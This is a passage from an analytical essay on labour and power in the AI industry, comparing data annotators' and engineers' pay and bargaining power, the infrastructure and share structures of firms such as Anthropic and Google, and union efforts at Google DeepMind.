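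The specialised tasks are also rare. Most of Yang's interviewees drew boxes round objects or labelled audio, often for as little as A$6 a day, and 404 Media reports that data labellers in Kenya often earn a few dollars a day. Ten interviews are too few to show how many people work at each rate, but they show that living in a rich country or having an engineer's skills does not guarantee a job as an engineer.

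## Who holds power and who gains in AI companies

Muldoon, Graham and Cant argue that the extraction machine uses Li, and their argument doesn't depend on her salary. A highly paid engineer may still have to work on whatever the owners choose, with equipment she could never buy, in a system built to enrich shareholders.

### Infrastructural power

"Feeding the Machine" calls the owners' advantage infrastructural power. It comes from owning "the computational power and storage needed to train large foundation models", in words quoted by Ethics Unwrapped. Foundation models are the general-purpose models behind chatbots and many other products. The largest companies control data centres, AI chips and undersea cables. A rival without this infrastructure has to rent it or stay small.

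An engineer is in a similar position. If she resigns, she keeps her knowledge but loses access to the chips, and only a handful of other companies have enough of them for her to continue the same work. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the industry, likewise argues that Google, Meta and Microsoft became dominant by gathering so much data, computing infrastructure and money that they could outcompete or buy their rivals. Graham told NU-Q Views that a failure at Amazon Web Services, which had just disrupted much of the internet, showed how many essential services one American company could take down.

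Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Computing and infrastructure took 57 per cent of revenue over the first nine months of the year, 吕 (2026) reports in *Anthropic更新招股书*. In the third quarter they cost about $9.9 billion, more than half of all operating expenses.

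But Anthropic rents much of this equipment. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, found $417 billion in future leases in Anthropic's first filing. Some of its partners rely on outside finance to build the data centres, so even they may not have the money yet. A company can evidently reach the front of the industry without owning many data centres, as long as investors will pay the rent. This fits Muldoon, Graham and Cant's broader claim about capital better than their definition. Renting also means that much of the gain goes to landlords and chipmakers before Anthropic's shareholders receive any.

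### What lead firms could change

Graham says lead firms have the "potential power" to impose decent conditions throughout a supply chain. They pay for the labelling, so they can write wages, contract lengths and inspections into their agreements with suppliers, and a supplier that refuses may lose the order. Clients had asked for some of the better conditions at Sama, which gives his claim some support.

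Money is not much of an obstacle to raising annotators' pay. Doubling the pay of 10,000 annotators who earn Anita's $1.16 an hour and work 2,000 hours a year would cost another $23.2 million a year. Anthropic spent that much on computing roughly every five hours in the third quarter. The comparison only gives a sense of scale, because Anthropic may not use anyone paid at that rate.

However, extra money paid by a lead firm may not reach workers. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for labelling violent and sexual text, while the workers who did the labelling took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. To make sure the money reaches workers, a lead firm would have to specify the wage itself and check that they received it.

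Graham hoped in 2024 that the European Union's supply chain directive would push companies to do this, because few would give up selling to Europeans. The EU has since restricted the directive to very large companies and postponed it until 2029. Lead firms seem to have the power he describes, but little currently obliges them to use it.

### What "exploited" could mean for an engineer

In everyday use, "exploited" means underpaid, which describes Anita much better than Li. AlgeriaTech's *The AI Premium Is Real*, citing the salary site Levels.fyi, gives median yearly pay, including shares, of $288,000 for software engineers at Google and $555,000 for those at OpenAI. But even highly paid engineers can get less than they would in an open market. In 2015 Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit over agreements not to recruit one another's staff.

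"Exploited" can also mean that someone else controls a person's work and benefits from it. Ethics Unwrapped reads the book this way, and the definition fits Li's complaints. But it also fits most people with a boss. A hospital doctor carries out policies she did not choose, and few would call her exploited for that alone.

Karl Marx used the word for workers who produce more value than they receive in wages, with the owner keeping the difference. He measured the rate of exploitation as

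s / v

where s is the surplus the owner keeps and v is the wage. Suppose an engineer earns $300,000 and adds $900,000 of value, while an annotator earns $2,000 and adds $3,000. The engineer's rate is 2 and the annotator's is 0.5. On this measure the engineer is four times as exploited, which is a good reason not to rely on it when deciding who most needs help.

It is also hard to apply to real companies. Alphabet, Google's parent, made a profit of about $132 billion in 2025 with some 190,000 employees, or nearly $700,000 per employee, which is more than twice the median pay of a Google engineer. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, so its engineers might not count as exploited, though they do much the same job as Google's. Alphabet's profit per employee also reflects its chips, its hold on internet search and the work of people it doesn't employ,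 including annotators, and nobody has a reliable way of working out how much Li contributes to it.

### Scarcity, shares and the freedom to leave

Economists who think pay reflects what a worker's skill adds would ask what the company would lose without her. At an AI company, that loss can be enormous. At Anthropic's recent rate of spending, an engineer who finds a way to do the same work with 1 per cent less computing saves the company almost $100 million a quarter.

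That makes the pay offers of 2025 easier to understand. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and AlgeriaTech repeats reports of packages worth up to $300 million over four years. Meta did not confirm these figures, but it said that pay, particularly for "AI talent", would be the second-largest cause of its rising costs in 2026, after infrastructure, according to The Republic's *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026* (2025).

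The same arithmetic supports the authors' argument. At a start-up that spends $1 million on computing, the engineer's idea would save only $10,000. Her skill is worth so much because somebody else has already bought or rented the chips. Neither the engineer nor the company can produce the saving alone, so how they divide it depends on which can more easily replace the other. In 2025 several very rich companies wanted the same few researchers, who did extremely well, but most engineers are easier to replace.

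Many engineers own shares in the AI companies they work for, which further complicates the authors' picture by making it hard to argue that these companies enrich shareholders at their engineers' expense. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion worth of their shares, and few annotators can expect anything similar.

Owning shares does not necessarily bring much control, however. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic's filing sets up five classes of common stock and offers only one for sale. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders will largely run the company through a special share of their own for as long as enough of them stay. Together with the employees, they can also overrule the trust that is meant to guard the company's mission.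 The employees therefore have a say, but mainly when they side with the founders.

Those founders are perhaps the best evidence for the rival view. They included leading researchers who left OpenAI, started a competitor and kept control of it. But they needed billions of dollars from Amazon and Google, and they gained their power by becoming owners, which very few engineers can do.

OpenAI's staff used the threat of leaving to greater immediate effect. When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter saying they might move to Microsoft unless he came back and the board resigned. He returned within days, and most of the board left. Annotators could not have done this. But Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had promised the staff jobs, and the crisis had threatened a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at $86 billion.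 The letter shows that engineers can defeat a board when nearly all of them act together and a company with plenty of computing power will hire them, but not that they can defeat their investors.

### Protests and unions at Google

Google's engineers have tried to change decisions that made commercial sense for the company. In 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, and several resigned. Google gave up the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons.

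Google dropped the promise in February 2025. Nolan (2026) reports in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that in April 2026 the company agreed to let the US Defense Department use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". More than 600 employees signed a letter of protest, but Google kept the deal. Current and former staff told Nolan that layoffs, cost-cutting and spending on AI had weakened their position since 2018. Protest had also become riskier, as Google had dismissed about 50 people in 2024 after sit-ins over a contract with the Israeli government.

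Workers have had no more success when acting together across companies. In February 2026, worker groups from Amazon, Google and Microsoft issued a joint statement, Amazon Employees for Climate Justice's *Major worker organizations unite against dangerous AI demands* (2026), opposing the Pentagon's demands to drop limits on military AI. By May, all three companies had agreed to contracts of the kind the groups opposed.

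The difference from OpenAI is probably due in part to the share of staff involved. The 600 people who signed the letter were about 0.3 per cent of Alphabet's workforce, whereas nine in ten of OpenAI's staff had threatened to leave.

Staff at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, are trying to form a union. In May 2026, 98 per cent of the Communication Workers Union members there who voted were in favour, though staff outside the union had no vote. They want an independent ethics body and the right to refuse projects on moral grounds. Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily and offered mediated talks, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The talks made no progress, and on 12 November two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can order a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's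 *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which draws on a report in WIRED. Staff expect to vote in the coming months.

Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, makes a good case for their chances. DeepMind worries about losing researchers, who are hard to replace, and has had no layoffs in years. Her sources support the union, so they have reason to sound confident. One of them, Sofia Liguori, had already resigned over military contracts, as Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. After Liguori published a clause that banned staff for life from disparaging DeepMind, the company began looking at ways to amend it. Her well-publicised resignation seems to have prompted this, but it does not seem to have changed any military contract.

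DeepMind argues that even if the union won the ballot, the company would have to negotiate only over things like hours and holidays. British law largely supports this position. Compulsory recognition covers only pay, hours and holidays, which engineers complain about least, and the union would need Google's agreement to negotiate over anything else.

### Bargaining power when AI writes the code

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, which could strengthen or weaken the position of the engineers who remain. If ten engineers can do the work of fifty, their employer might keep all ten and build more, which would make each of them more important than before. Or it might keep only two, who would have less bargaining power because eight other capable people would want their jobs.

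Companies so far seem to be doing some of both. Overall hiring at large technology companies has fallen 25 per cent since 2019, but engineering hiring has fallen only 11 per cent, according to figures from the investment firm SignalFire in IT Brew's *‘AI code apocalypse’ hasn’t hit engineers as hard*. Fortune (2026) reported that job adverts for software developers on Indeed rose 14 per cent in the year to April 2026, and that almost half of them mentioned AI. Median basic salary offers at venture-backed start-ups had also risen to $200,000 by March, a quarter more than in 2022, according to Levels.fyi figures published in Fortune (2026).

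Beginners have done much worse. Pave's *Artificial Intelligence Isn't Killing the Software Engineer (Yet)* reports that the entry-level share of software engineers fell from 22.9 to 16.7 per cent between late 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, while the senior share rose from 9.1 to 11.6 per cent. An article published by Northeastern University says companies "kept the senior engineer and dropped the apprenticeship". These figures cover software engineers in general, and machine learning specialists may be doing better.

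Experienced staff are not safe either. Meta laid off more than 8,000 people in May 2026, according to Belasco's *We Just Formed the Largest Tech Union in America* (2026). According to KQED's *4,500 Google Employees Demand Job Security Amid Big Tech Layoffs* (2026), Google has reportedly cut between 1,500 and 3,000 engineers this year, and 4,500 of its employees petitioned in July for guaranteed severance and other protections. KQED adds that companies including Meta, Amazon and Oracle have justified layoffs by the need to spend more on AI, including on data centres. Muldoon, Graham and Cant would predict something close to this, with owners cutting wages to pay for infrastructure.

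The engineers' advantage may also be temporary. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing as describing a core plan of "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI. The company expects that AI may soon double the pace of progress, though it has not found that any existing model does so. Researchers who can direct such systems might become more valuable for a while, but if the plan succeeds completely, few of them could gain bargaining power by threatening to leave. Some DeepMind staff want a union now, before employers can claim that AI could replace them.

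### Organising with annotators

Muldoon, Graham and Cant propose that workers organise across countries and job levels. Graham expects isolated efforts to achieve little that lasts, because clients can easily move annotators' work elsewhere, but he thinks workers acting together could demand better conditions for everyone in the network. Engineers would bring advantages that annotators lack, because they are hard to replace and work inside the lead firm.

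What engineers would get in return is less obvious. Annotators could tell them where the training data came from and what went wrong with it, which might have helped Li. A strike would also be more effective if annotators joined it. A chatbot keeps working for some time after its researchers walk out, but a company that loses both its researchers and the people who supply and check its data will struggle to produce the next version.

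The two groups also increasingly share a grievance over monitoring at work. In May 2026 Meta employees began a petition against a programme that collects data on their computer use to train AI models. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports that more than 1,600 signed. Sama had also monitored its annotators' screens, but Meta's employees have the further worry that their work will teach a model to do their jobs, so they too are feeding the machine in the book's sense.

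British law does not protect people who strike in support of workers at another employer, so a London engineer who walked out over pay in Gulu could lose her job. American law also restricts such strikes. Annotators risk even more, as YouTube Music contractors in Texas found. They worked for the outsourcing company Cognizant and voted 41 to 0 in 2023 to join the Alphabet Workers Union, which admits both Google's own staff and contract workers. The US labour board ruled that Google was their joint employer and had to negotiate. Google refused, and the workers lost their jobs in February 2024 when the contract ended.

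That union, which has existed since 2021, is the closest to what the authors propose. It includes workers at different job levels but mostly does not extend across borders. Content moderators' unions formed an international alliance in Nairobi in 2025, but without engineers. Neither the union nor the alliance has won an agreement that covers a whole production network.

Engineers could help without striking. DeepMind's staff, for example, could add minimum wages for workers at data suppliers to their list of demands. Google would not have to negotiate over this demand, but the same is true of military contracts, and a wage clause would cost it far less than a concession on those contracts.
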